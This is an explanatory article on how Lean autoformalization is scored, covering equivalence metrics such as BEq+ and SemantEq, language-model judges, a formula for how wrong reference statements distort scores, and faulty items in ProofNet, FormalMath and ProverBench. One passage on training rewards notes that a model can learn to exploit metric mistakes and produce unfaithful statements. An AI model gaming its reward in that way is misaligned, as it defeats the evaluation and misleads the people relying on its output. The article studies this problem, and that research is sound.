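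Poiroux and colleagues built a larger test set, ProofNetVerif, from translations they had judged by hand. Each of its 3,752 entries contains the English exercise, the reference, a model's translation and a label, and 1,142 of the translations are labeled correct. The references are almost certainly those of ProofNet#, because the human evaluation used that version, but Poiroux and colleagues do not say so outright in the preprint. The labels are based on comparing the translation with the English, so an error in the reference can cause a metric that compares the translation with the reference to disagree with the label.

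| Metric | Precision | Recall | Recall, shortest third of references | Recall, longest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq_L | 100% | 30.9% | 39.9% | 17.2% |
| BEq+ | 98.0% | 48.3% | 62.5% | 29.6% |

BEq+ accepted about 550 of the 1,142 correct translations and about 11 incorrect ones. It rejected correct translations of long statements more often, because those have more parts to match.

Recall varies widely between test sets. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), a paper on a rival metric that compares the structure of two statements, reports that BEq accepted only 8 of 49 correct translations (16.3%) in a ProofNet sample. Recall on one test set is therefore a poor guide to recall on another, and can't be used reliably to convert a BEq score into an accuracy.

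A metric with low recall understates a system's accuracy. On the test half of ProofNet#, GPT-4o's accuracy was 45.1% by human judgment and 23.4% by BEq+. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 12.0% and 9.2%. BEq+ ranked the two models in the same order as human judgment did, but the gap between them was 14 points instead of 33.

Poiroux and colleagues argue that the order matters most, because researchers mainly use these scores to compare systems. They compared each metric with human accuracy across 65 combinations of model and method:

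| Metric | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Type-check rate | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| BEq_L | 0.966 | 0.846 |
| BEq+ | 0.974 | 0.872 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Kendall's measures agreement about order. If there are no ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.872 means that BEq+ and the human judges ranked about 94% of pairs of settings the same way, compared with 78% for the type-check rate and the judges.

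These correlations partly reflect the large differences between the systems, whose accuracies ranged from a few percent to 45%. BEq+ is less reliable when two systems are close in accuracy. For example, on the validation exercises, choosing among GPT-4o's well-formed translations by majority vote was better than choosing at random according to human judgment (45.4% against 43.2%) but worse according to BEq+ (21.3% against 23.5%).

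### Are some of the labels wrong?

Li and colleagues reviewed part of ProofNetVerif, starting with the 1,303 test entries that still worked in their version of Lean. Of the 471 translations labeled equivalent to their references, they relabeled 102 as not equivalent. With the new labels, BEq+'s recall on these entries rose from 48.8% to 61.8%, and its precision fell from 96.6% to 95.8%.

They also present a stricter metric, SemantEq. To get from one statement to the other, a proof may only rearrange the logic, specialize a variable, weaken a claim, or rewrite part of a statement with a library theorem that asserts an equation or an equivalence, such as `Nat.even_iff`. Their program inspects the finished proof, in the form that Lean's kernel checks, to make sure that it depends on the other statement. On the revised labels, SemantEq had a recall of 65.6% and accepted no incorrect pairs.

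The revised labels are not an independent test of SemantEq. The researchers reviewed 88 of the 102 entries because their own programs had failed to establish equivalence, although a person made each final decision. They did not review the entries labelled "not equivalent", where errors would have counted against BEq+ and SemantEq differently. The original labels compare the translation with the English, while the revised labels compare it with the reference, so a translation could be right under the first standard and wrong under the second. SemantEq also had higher recall (51.4%) and precision (100%) than BEq+ on the original labels, so the ranking of the two metrics does not depend on the revision.

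Li and colleagues also applied their checks to proofs written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the best prompt, the model and the checker together accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%) and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones. The checks make it possible to use a strong prover without accepting every pair of true statements as equivalent.

### Language-model judges

Many recent papers use a language model as the judge because it can compare a translation directly with the English. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on Lean translations of 500 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Half of the translations were correct. People had checked all the correct ones and 200 of the incorrect ones, and the remaining 50 did not compile.

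| Judge | Accuracy | Correct translations accepted | Incorrect translations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 95.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge by the group | 87.0% | 88.4% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 95.6% | 60.0% |

The last column probably understates the problem, because the 50 translations that did not compile should be easy to reject. If Gemini rejected all of them, it accepted 43 of the other 200, or 21.5%.

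Judges tend to overestimate how many translations are correct, whereas BEq+ tends to underestimate it. If a system translates 10% of exercises correctly, a judge with Gemini's rates would accept about 25% of the translations, while BEq+ with its rates on ProofNetVerif would accept about 5%. The judge's false acceptances matter more for weaker systems, because more of their translations are incorrect.

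Model judges agree with experts less often on harder mathematics. For *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) had people label 200 translations of graduate-level theorems and definitions. The larger of two CriticLean judges agreed with 86.4% of the labels on Peng and colleagues' set, but with only 75% of those on the graduate-level theorem statements. The smaller one fell from 84.4% to 56%. GPT-5.2, given examples from the same collection, agreed with 80% of the labels on the theorem statements. Stronger models are now available, and GPT-6 Astra did much better in Feng and colleagues' test when the context settled the answer.

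### What do papers report in 2026?

Patel and colleagues report the share of translations that compile, the share that a judge rates as faithful among those, and the product of the two, which they call correctness. They chose the larger CriticLean judge over GPT-5.2 because it is open and cheaper to run. They could not have used BEq+ because their benchmark, which has about 52,000 items from 103 textbooks, includes no Lean references. The best system scored 9.8% on theorem statements, but the judge was wrong about a quarter of the graduate-level statements, so the true figure could be quite different.

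*MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar checks for a translation model, averaged over six benchmarks. It counts an exercise as solved if any of eight attempts passes. By this measure, the model scored 88.1% for compiling and 72.4% for consistency with the English. Allowing eight attempts also gives a judge more chances to accept an incorrect translation. If a judge accepted each incorrect translation with a probability of 17.2%, independently of the others, it would accept at least one in eight 78% of the time. Real judges probably repeat their decisions on similar attempts, so the effect is likely to be smaller.

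Metrics are also used as rewards in training. Pu and colleagues rewarded their model when its translation compiled and a language-model judge rated it consistent. *AIProver* uses BEq+ as a reward and gives half credit if only one of the two directions succeeds, so that a slightly weaker or stronger statement earns more than an unrelated one. In both cases the model can learn to exploit mistakes in the metric. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained with a metric that accepts unfaithful statements will learn to produce them.

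## How do wrong references change accuracy scores?

BEq+ and similar metrics treat the reference as the correct answer. If the reference is wrong, a correct translation usually fails, and a translation with the same mistake passes. For example, the original reference for the exercise on groups of order 312 leaves out the requirements on p, so a translation that includes them will probably be marked wrong, while one that also omits them passes.

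A wrong reference lowers a model's score when it causes a correct translation to be marked wrong, and raises the score when a mistaken translation matches it. These effects rarely cancel out. A strong model can lose more points than a weak one because more of its translations are correct, and it can gain fewer because it makes fewer mistakes that could match a faulty reference. Wrong references therefore tend to make the difference between models' scores smaller than the difference in their actual accuracy.

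### A formula for the score

The size of the effect depends on four quantities:

- e, the share of references that are wrong;
- a, the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of exercises it translates correctly;
- r, the share of correct translations that the metric recognises when the reference is right;
- c, the share of wrong references that the model's translations match.

The model's score is then

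score = (1 − e) · a · r + e · c

The term (1 − e) · a · r covers exercises with sound references, where the model has to translate correctly and the metric has to mark the translation as correct. The term e · c covers exercises with wrong references, where the model scores by matching the reference, regardless of what the exercise means. If the model's statement is also unfaithful, the match is a coincidental agreement.

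The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate on exercises with right and wrong references, and that the metric never passes a wrong translation when the reference is right.

To isolate the effect of the references, suppose the metric recognises every correct translation (r = 1). Let e, the share of faulty entries, be either 31.8%, as Poiroux's group found, or 56%, as reported in *Ground False*. The table compares two hypothetical models that translate 80% and 60% of the exercises correctly.

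| | e = 31.8% | e = 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, c = 0 | 68.2% | 44.0% |
| 80% model, c = 0 | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| 60% model, c = 0 | 40.9% | 26.4% |
| Gap between the 80% and 60% models | 13.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 80% model, c = 10% | 57.7% | 40.8% |
| 60% model, c = 30% | 50.5% | 43.2% |
| Gap between the 80% and 60% models | about 7 points | −2.4 points |

If 31.8% of the references are wrong, even a perfect model cannot score above 68.2% unless it matches some of the wrong ones. If 56% are wrong, the limit is 44%. A true gap of 20 points between two models shrinks to 13.6 points at the lower error rate and 8.8 at the higher one if neither model matches any wrong references. If the weaker model matches 30% of the wrong references and the stronger one 10%, the gap falls to about 7 points at the lower error rate, and at the higher rate the weaker model gets the better score.

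If no model matched a wrong reference, we could correct the scores by dividing them by 1 − e. With e = 31.8%, dividing a score of 54.6% by 0.682 gives back 80%. If c differs between models, we need to know each model's c to correct its score.

A smaller gap is also harder to tell from chance. The test half of ProofNet has 186 exercises. With scores of 80% and 60% on that many exercises, the gap is more than four times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. A gap of 13.6 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, and a gap of 7 points only about 1.4 times, too little to show that one model is better. (These figures treat the two models' results as independent. Comparing the models exercise by exercise would be somewhat more sensitive.)

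### When does the ranking reverse?

Give the stronger model the values a₁ and c₁ and the weaker one a₂ and c₂. The weaker model gets the higher score when

e · (c₂ − c₁) > (1 − e) · r · (a₁ − a₂)

In the table, the stronger model is 20 points more accurate, but the weaker one matches wrong references 20 points more often. With r = 1, these differences cancel out when half of the references are wrong, so the weaker model scores higher when 56% are wrong but not when 31.8% are.

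If 31.8% of the references are wrong, the weaker model's match rate on those references would have to be 42.9 percentage points higher than the stronger model's for the two to change places. This is impossible if only mistranslations match wrong references, because the weaker model mistranslates only 40% of the exercises. Models with closer accuracies can change places more easily. For accuracies of 70% and 60%, a 21.4-point difference in match rates on the wrong references is enough.

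Weaker models also benefit even if their mistakes are no more likely than a stronger model's to match the annotators' mistakes. Suppose that, on exercises with wrong references, half of each model's mistranslations match the reference. The 80% model then has c = 10% and the 60% model has c = 20%, because the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. The 20-point gap between them falls to 10.5 points at the lower reference error rate and 3.2 points at the higher one.

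Low recall can make a reversal more likely, because a metric that misses many correct translations will still accept a word-for-word copy of a wrong reference. With r = 61.8%, a recall that Li and colleagues measured for BEq+, the ranking of the 80% and 60% models reverses once 38% of the references are wrong, instead of 50%. At e = 31.8% their scores would be 36.9% and 34.8%, almost a tie. These figures assume that c stays at 10% and 30%. If the metric misses matches with wrong references as often as it misses correct translations, r scales both parts of the formula equally and doesn't change the ranking.

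### False references in an equivalence check

An equivalence metric accepts a translation only if the translation and the reference can each be derived from the other. Whether a correct translation passes therefore depends on how the reference is wrong. Below, T is a correct translation of a true exercise and R is the reference.

| Reference R | Deriving T from R | Deriving R from T |
|---|---|---|
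| False (Rudin 4.15) | Possible in principle, because a false statement implies everything | Impossible |
| True but weaker than the exercise (order 312) | Requires a proof of the missing part | Usually easy |
| True but stronger than the exercise (Axler 3.8) | Usually easy | Requires a proof of the extra part |
| Vacuous | Requires a proof of T itself | R is provable without T |

Rudin's exercise 4.15 is an example of a false reference. The reference concludes `Monotone f` ("f is increasing"), while a correct translation concludes `Monotone f ∨ Antitone f`. The translation follows from the reference in one step, but the reference can't be derived from the translation, because the translation is provable and the reference is false.

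*Ground False* counts 104 false references among 367. If all the exercises are true, a perfect translation system could match at most 263 of the references, or 71.7%, however good the metric is. But some exercises are false as worded, and a faithful translation of one of these can match a false reference. A literal translation of Herstein's exercise 2.3.16, for instance, omits the same condition as its reference and should pass.

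For the 100 references that are unfaithful but not false, the result depends on the metric. A metric with an unlimited prover would accept every true translation, including mistranslations that happen to be true. A strict metric would reject correct translations of these exercises, lowering the ceiling to 44%. BEq+ should come close to the strict result, except where its finishing tactics can prove the difference between the statements. In Axler's exercise 3.8, a model can lose its point over a harmless difference, because the more general reference does not follow from a faithful translation without a separate argument about infinite-dimensional spaces.

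A false reference can also match a translation that is false for a different reason. Suppose a model translates Rudin's exercise 4.15 with `Antitone`, Mathlib's word for decreasing functions:

```lean
-- reference
(f : ℝ → ℝ) (hc : Continuous f) (ho : IsOpenMap f) : Monotone f
-- translation
(f : ℝ → ℝ) (hc : Continuous f) (ho : IsOpenMap f) : Antitone f
```

Both statements are false and have opposite conclusions about f, but each implies the other. If f is continuous and open, so is −f. By the translation, −f is decreasing, so f is increasing, which is the reference's conclusion. The same argument works in the other direction.

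BEq+ probably misses this argument because its fixed strategies do not replace f with −f. A strong prover could find it, or use the counterexample f(x) = −x to derive a contradiction from the reference. A metric that uses such a prover therefore needs limits on the proof, such as the checks by Li and colleagues.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare the parts of the statements instead of the whole theorems. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) describes a method for choosing among a model's candidate translations. It counts two statements as equivalent only if their premises are equivalent and their conclusions are equivalent. In the example above, the premises are the same, but "f is increasing" and "f is decreasing" are different properties, so the two statements don't count as equivalent.

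The definition assumes that the premises do not contradict each other, since any two contradictory sets of premises are equivalent. The variables of the two statements also have to correspond, and n variables can pair up in n! ways. The method does not detect an error when the translation has exactly the same mistake as the reference, because both parts then match.

### Which wrong references do models match?

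Poiroux and colleagues found examples of coincidental agreement when they checked whether their models had memorised references. They compared the models' translations of the validation exercises with Vishwakarma's Lean 4 port, ignoring spacing, comments and theorem names. They found nine references that at least one model had reproduced exactly. No model reproduced more than four, or 2.2% of the exercises. Two of the nine were also examples in the prompt, and the group excluded these two from its results. They considered most of the matches very short and "almost unavoidable".

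At least three of the nine references are wrong:

```lean
-- Herstein 2.1.27
[Group G] [Fintype G] : ∃ (m : ℕ), ∀ (a : G), a ^ m = 1
-- Herstein 4.3.25
(I : Ideal (Matrix (Fin 2) (Fin 2) ℝ)) : I = ⊥ ∨ I = ⊤
-- Dummit and Foote 1.1.34 (hypothesis only)
(hx_inf : ∀ n : ℕ, x ^ n ≠ 1)
```

The reference for Herstein's exercise 2.1.27 has the same fault as the one for exercise 2.1.26, because it allows an exponent of 0.

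Exercise 4.3.25 is to show that the only ideals of the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices are the zero ideal (`⊥`) and the whole ring (`⊤`). Herstein's ideals are closed under multiplication by ring elements on both sides, but Mathlib's `Ideal` requires this only for multiplication on the left. The matrices whose second column is zero form an ideal in Mathlib's sense, so the reference is false.

The exercise from Dummit and Foote, one of the two examples in the prompt, asks for a proof that the powers of an element x of infinite order are all different. The Lean hypothesis requires that no power of x with a natural-number exponent is the identity. But x⁰ is the identity, so the hypothesis can never hold and the statement is vacuously true.

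A metric that used this port would count a copy of any of these statements as correct. People judging by hand can overlook the same mistake. Poiroux and colleagues discuss another model's translation of Herstein's exercise 4.3.25, which has the same conclusion about `Ideal` and also introduces an unused commutative ring. They classify it as nearly correct and mention only the unused ring as a fault. The annotators, the models and the judges all seem to have treated `Ideal` as having its textbook meaning.

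Exact copies of wrong references were still rare in this check. A model could have had at most two exact matches that did not come from the prompt. If the 118 faulty entries are spread evenly over the two halves of ProofNet, the validation half has about 59 of them, so two matches would be about 3% of the wrong references. BEq+ would find more matches, since it also accepts copies with renamed variables or small changes in form. But the values of 10% and 30% for c in the worked example are illustrative assumptions, and this check does not show that they are typical.

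### Shared habits and memorised references

Models and annotators can independently make the same mistakes because some wrong translations look right, such as `ℕ` for "positive integer" and `Monotone` for "monotonic".

The worked examples in a prompt can also teach a model the annotators' habits, so it may add or drop conditions as they did. Poiroux and colleagues used the twelve examples from the original *ProofNet* paper, updated them to Lean 4, and deliberately left possible mistakes in place so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. One of these examples is the vacuous statement about elements of infinite order. Another is about linear dependence in an n-dimensional vector space. The English statement takes more than n vectors, but the Lean version requires more than n + 1 and adds to the conclusion that the coefficients sum to zero.

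Memorisation could raise c much further. Suppose a model has memorised half of the original references and reproduces them word for word, and translates the other exercises with an accuracy of 60%. If 31.8% of the references are wrong and the metric recognises every correct translation, the scores are:

| Model | Original references | Corrected references |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the references memorised, 60% accuracy on the rest | 70.5% | 64.1% |
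| Nothing memorised, 80% accuracy | 54.6% | 80.0% |

The model that memorised half of the original references leads the other model by 16 points when scored against them, but trails by 16 points when scored against the corrected references. Correction lowers its score because its copies of the faulty references fail, and raises the other model's score by more than 25 points. A score that falls after correction would therefore be a reason to suspect memorisation, although a model that shares many of the annotators' habits could show the same pattern. The evidence that the models tested so far memorised ProofNet is weak.

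### Where do the assumptions fail?

Models may be less accurate on the exercises with wrong references, because an exercise that people mistranslate is probably hard for a model as well. Write a_w for the accuracy on those exercises. If the metric recognises every correct translation and the model matches no wrong references, then

score = a − e · a_w

Wrong references lower a model's score by the share of all exercises that have a wrong reference and that the model translates correctly. A model with an overall accuracy of 60% but only 40% on exercises with wrong references would score 47.3% at e = 31.8%, instead of the 40.9% in the first table. The ceiling stays at 68.2% because a perfect model has a_w = 1.

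Uneven accuracy can shrink the measured gap between models further. Suppose the 80% model is equally accurate on all exercises, while the 60% model is 30% accurate on those with wrong references and 74% accurate on the others. Most of the stronger model's advantage is then on exercises where correct answers are marked wrong. The models would score 54.6% and 50.5%, a gap of about 4 points instead of 20.

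The recall r also differs between models. The table uses Poiroux and colleagues' results on the test half of ProofNet#. Its last column divides the BEq+ score by the human-judged accuracy.

| Model and method | Accuracy (people) | BEq+ score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, single answer | 22.8% | 16.8% | 0.74 |
| Llemma 34B, chosen from 50 answers | 28.3% | 14.7% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, single answer | 31.0% | 18.5% | 0.60 |
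| GPT-4o, chosen from 50 answers | 45.1% | 23.4% | 0.52 |

Llemma 34B ranked above GPT-4-turbo in human judgments but below it on BEq+. Similarly, on the validation half, single answers by GPT-4o scored higher than Llemma 34B's chosen answers on BEq+ (16.4% against 13.1%) but lower in human judgments (26.2% against 29.5%). These reversals occurred on corrected references, so they can happen without many wrong references. They may come from the errors that remain in ProofNet#, or from differences in the length of the exercises that each model gets right, since BEq+ misses more correct translations of long statements. Each reversal involves only a handful of exercises, so chance may explain some of it.

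The assumption that the metric passes no wrong translations when the reference is correct is closer to the truth for BEq+. On ProofNetVerif, BEq+ accepted about 11 of the 2,610 translations labeled incorrect, or 0.4%. At that rate, false acceptances would add less than half a percentage point to a model's score. The effect could be larger if a model learned to exploit the metric.

### What have researchers measured?

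*Ground False* claims that equivalence metrics "compress model gaps through capping and coincidental agreement". The formula gives the same two effects, but not their size for real models. The paper's abstract names no models or metrics and gives no scores before and after correction, so the claim does not confirm any of the worked numbers above.

Poiroux and colleagues warn that wrong references "can severely bias the results" of metrics such as BEq, but in the preprint they score ProofNet translations only against the corrected version, ProofNet#. We can estimate the scores on the uncorrected references by assuming that the corrected ones are right, that the 118 faulty entries are typical of the rest, and that no translation matches a faulty reference. GPT-4o's BEq+ score would fall from 23.4% to 16.0%, and Llama 3 8B's from 9.2% to 6.3%. The gap between them would shrink from 14.2 to 9.7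 points. To measure the real change, someone would have to score the same translations against both sets of references.

The closest thing to such a measurement is the relabeling by Li and colleagues, which changed 102 of 471 labels to "not equivalent". We can treat the 471 translations as the output of a model with perfect accuracy, because people had judged them correct against the English. In the formula, a is then 1 and e is 102/471, or 21.7%. After the relabeling, the recall of BEq+ on the other 369 was 61.8%, so r = 0.618. The recall figures before and after imply that BEq+ had accepted about 2 of the 102, so c is about 2%:

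0.783 × 1 × 0.618 + 0.217 × 0.02 ≈ 0.488

This is the 48.8% recall that Li and colleagues found with the original labels. The agreement doesn't test the formula, since c comes from the same figures, but it separates two causes of the low recall. BEq+ missed 141 translations that match their references, and it rejected about 100 others, apparently because the reference makes a different claim. Applying the formula to BEq+ therefore requires the 61.8% recall, because the 48.8% recall already includes the effect of mismatched references and using it would count that effect twice.

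The 21.7% figure is not an error rate for ProofNet#. Some of the 102 translations may themselves contain mistakes that the first judges overlooked. The same exercise can also appear many times with different translations, so a single bad reference may account for several pairs. Li and colleagues' own programs had failed on most of the 102 pairs, and BEq+ would probably reject many of those too, which helps explain why c is so low.

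*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) reports similar results for ProofNetVerif. Its metric, ACE, has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for pairs it cannot settle. The paper divides the data into three groups. The names suggest that the "disagreement-equivalent" group contains pairs whose "equivalent" label is disputed.

| Group | Accepted by BEq+ | Accepted by ACE | Rejected by ACE | Inconclusive |
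|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-equivalent | 60.7% | 56.5% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| Disagreement-equivalent | 2.4% | 0.3% | 81.8% | 17.9% |
| Inequivalent | 0.1% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 11.0% |

BEq+ accepted the undisputed pairs at almost the rate that Li and colleagues found after relabeling, and accepted very few of the disputed ones. If the disputed translations are faithful to the English, these metrics almost never credit a model for a correct translation that differs from the reference. Neither set of results shows how often an incorrect translation matches an incorrect reference.

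### Which scores are unaffected?

Wrong references do not affect type-check rates or human judgments against the English, so they do not change the accuracies in the original *ProofNet* paper or the 45.1% for GPT-4o. They also do not affect a language-model judge that sees only the English and the translation. Such scores can still be wrong for other reasons. For example, a judge who takes Mathlib's `Ideal` to mean a two-sided ideal will accept the false version of Herstein's exercise 4.3.25.

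BLEU, BEq and BEq+ scores depend on the references, so results on the uncorrected ports are not comparable with results on ProofNet#. Comparing these scores with human judgments is also risky. Poiroux and colleagues describe the best earlier results on ProofNet as ranging from 16.1% to 18.9%. The lower figure is the human-judged result from the original paper. The higher one belongs to the system that Liu and colleagues introduced with BEq, so it is probably a BEq score against uncorrected references. If so, the formula with e = 31.8%, c = 0 and the 72.9% recall that Liu and colleagues measured would put the system's true accuracy near 38%. Recall varies too much between test sets for this estimate to be reliable, but it shows that the two systems' true accuracies could differ much more than the reported figures suggest.

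### Proving

Wrong references affect proving scores too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems with mechanically proved defects from four datasets and corrected the statements by hand. The original statements were unprovable, so neither of the two provers they tested solved any of them. After the correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. References that are too weak raise scores because they are easier to prove than the exercises. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the provers on the repaired statements in ProofNet#, their pass rates fell.

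## Do other undergraduate-level datasets have the same errors?

Other datasets contain the same kinds of error, though some have far fewer than ProofNet. *Ground False* audited six more benchmarks and judged between 4.8% and 60.0% of the references in each to be unfaithful, compared with 56% for ProofNet. The abstract does not name the six benchmarks or give the number of statements examined in each. Chance is unlikely to explain the spread from 4.8% to 60.0% unless the samples were tiny, since with 100 statements from a benchmark, the margin of error around 60% would be about 10 points.

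The team concludes that quality depends mainly on the "curatorial process", meaning how people chose, translated and checked the statements. Testing this conclusion requires an error rate and a description of the process for each dataset, and few undergraduate-level datasets come with both.

The collection that Feng and colleagues assembled labels 46 of 77 items from ProofNet-Verified as unfaithful, and 149 of 196 from LCS-Bench, a set on logic for computer science. These proportions are not error rates for the two datasets, because the collection apparently includes faulty originals alongside their corrections, and for 54 of its 460 items the researchers wrote a context to reverse the verdict.

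### What the automatic checkers found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the same checkers on several datasets. Most findings are warnings, and one statement can have several. A finding counts as machine-proved if it comes with a certificate that Lean can check.

| Dataset | Statements | Findings | Findings per 100 statements | Machine-proved | Of these, axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 58 | 141 | 0 |
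| FormalMath Lite, a selection from it | 425 | 213 | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 114 | 208 | 199 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 78 | 1 | 0 |
| ProofNet (DeepSeek's port) | 371 | 82 | 22 | 5 | 0 |

Apart from the axioms, every dataset in the table has between 1 and 3 machine-proved defects per 100 statements. We can't tell from these counts which dataset is most accurate.

*Ground False* judged about 41 ProofNet references unfaithful for each one that the checkers could prove defective. The ratio must be lower for FormalMath, since the same ratio would imply that more than 100% of its statements are unfaithful. The checkers probably catch a larger share of the errors in FormalMath because its school-level problems are often about concrete numbers.

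### FormalMath

FormalMath ranges from olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems in areas such as calculus and algebra. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an autoformalized corpus, meaning that software produced the Lean code. Only 66 of the 425 problems in FormalMath Lite are at undergraduate level. If the full set has a similar mix, its totals mainly reflect school mathematics.

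Of the 141 machine-proved defects, 55 are counterexamples. The other 86 are probably vacuous statements, because vacuity is the only other defect the checkers can certify in a file without axioms. FormalMath Lite has 6 defects. At the full set's rate it would have about 11, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

One FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d add up to 2ⁿ when d runs over the divisors of n. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version allows n = 0:

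```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The last two lines are a complete proof that is not in the dataset. Every natural number divides 0, but Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty to keep it finite. The sum for n = 0 is therefore 0, but 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis requires 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuous.

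The insight needed for the real exercise is that aₙ counts the strings of n zeros and ones that don't consist of a shorter string repeated. Each such string has n different rotations, so the strings fall into groups of n.

Restricting only the hypothesis to positive n would make the Lean statement false. For n = 0, the conclusion says that 0 divides a₀, which is true only if a₀ = 0, and nothing in the exercise determines a₀. Both lines need the condition:

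```lean
(ha : ∀ n, 0 < n → ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
∀ n, 0 < n → n ∣ a n
```

### ProverBench

DeepSeek released ProverBench in April 2025 with its prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Fifteen of the benchmark's 325 problems come from the AIME, an American school competition, and the other 310 from textbooks and tutorials. Rute (2025) complained in *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that DeepSeek's report describes no quality control. He and other users found a series of errors within a day.

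Rute's first example is false even in its English statement. It concerns a polynomial P of degree n that equals 0 at the even numbers and 1 at the odd numbers from 0 to n. According to the problem, P(n + 1) is 1 if n is even and 0 if n is odd. But for n = 1 the polynomial is P(x) = x, so P(2) is 2 instead of 0.

The claim fails for every n ≥ 1, as a standard identity for polynomials of degree n shows:

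P(0) − C(n+1, 1) · P(1) + C(n+1, 2) · P(2) − … ± P(n+1) = 0

Here C(n+1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n + 1. Up to k = n, only the terms with odd k are nonzero, and solving for the last term gives P(n + 1) = 2ⁿ if n is odd and 1 − 2ⁿ if n is even. 2ⁿ is never 0, and 1 − 2ⁿ is never 1, so even a perfect translation would be false. The actual translation also doesn't mention the degree of P.

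In another problem, p is a prime and N is the product of the numbers k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1. The claim is that dividing N by p leaves remainder 4 if p is one less than a multiple of 4, and remainder 0 if p is one more than a multiple of 4.

The Lean version defines N as this product:

```lean
(range (p - 1)).prod (λ k => k^2 + 1)
```

Its conclusion requires remainder 4 if p leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and remainder 0 for every other prime, including 2. Niels Voss disproved the theorem in Lean with p = 2 and blamed the conclusion for ignoring that case. The underlying error is that `range (p - 1)` runs from 0 to p − 2, so the product includes k = 0 and omits k = p − 1. With the correct range, the product for p = 2 would be 2, which leaves remainder 0 as required. Excluding p = 2 would not repair the theorem, because it also fails for p = 7. The Lean product is then 44,200,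 which leaves remainder 2, while the intended product is 1,635,400, which leaves remainder 4.

Even with the range corrected, the statement still fails for p = 3, because no number leaves remainder 4 when divided by 3. This error is in the English, which should say that N and 4 leave the same remainder when divided by p.

Some errors come from a Lean setting called auto-implicit, which turns an undeclared name into a new variable without a warning. One problem is to show that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ. The Lean hypothesis uses `z` for the sum, but the `z` in the conclusion is outside the scope of that definition. Lean treats it as a new variable that can be any positive integer, including 4kxy − 1 itself, so the statement is false. In a problem about the derivative of eˣ at x = e, the same setting turns `e` into an arbitrary real number, but this does no harm because the theorem is true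 for every real number.

### The axioms in ProverBench

An axiom in Lean is an unproved statement that later proofs may use. In one ProverBench problem, T is a linear function on pairs of integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The task is to show that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y.

The Lean version introduces T as a variable and states its first value as an axiom:

```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
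```

A second axiom gives the value at (0, 1), and the formula for T(x, y) is left to prove. The first axiom doesn't describe one particular T. It asserts that every linear function has the value 3 at (1, 0), including the function that is 0 everywhere. This gives 0 = 3, from which a prover can derive anything. The repair is to make the two facts hypotheses of the theorem:

```lean
theorem T_expression (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
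    (h10 : T (1, 0) = 3) (h01 : T (0, 1) = -5) :
    ∀ x y : ℤ, T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y := sorry
```

The checkers found 199 axioms, but the number of wrong problems is lower, because this one problem contains two. Alex Meiburg estimated in the thread that about a third of the dataset uses axioms. Not every axiom makes a problem contradictory. Thomas Zhu noticed that some state the result of an earlier part of the same exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote an axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. The machine-proved total for ProverBench therefore includes axioms that are bad practice but don't change what the theorem means.

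The other 9 machine-proved defects, 5 of them counterexamples, are a minimum count, so they don't establish what share of ProverBench is wrong. The examples in the thread don't either, since users posted only the faulty problems they noticed.

### PutnamBench and CombiBench

Like part of ProofNet, PutnamBench covers the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. It has versions in several proof assistants, and its Lean 4 part grew from 644 to 658 problems, according to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025). Ammanamanchi and colleagues did not run their checkers on it, and it is unclear from the abstract of *Ground False* whether it was among the six.

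Ammanamanchi and colleagues print two PutnamBench statements while discussing a software bug. Both match their problems, though one includes the answer. The contest problem was to find how many pairs of polynomials satisfy certain conditions, whereas the Lean version is to prove that there are 2ⁿ⁺¹. Two statements are too few to estimate PutnamBench's error rate.

In CombiBench, the combinatorics set, an early version of one problem had two errors. The problem is to prove that the segments joining 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The Lean version allowed points to coincide, which made it false, because 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint. It also counted each point as its own midpoint, which would have made the theorem too easy once the points were distinct. The maintainers later corrected both errors.

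### Newer textbook sets

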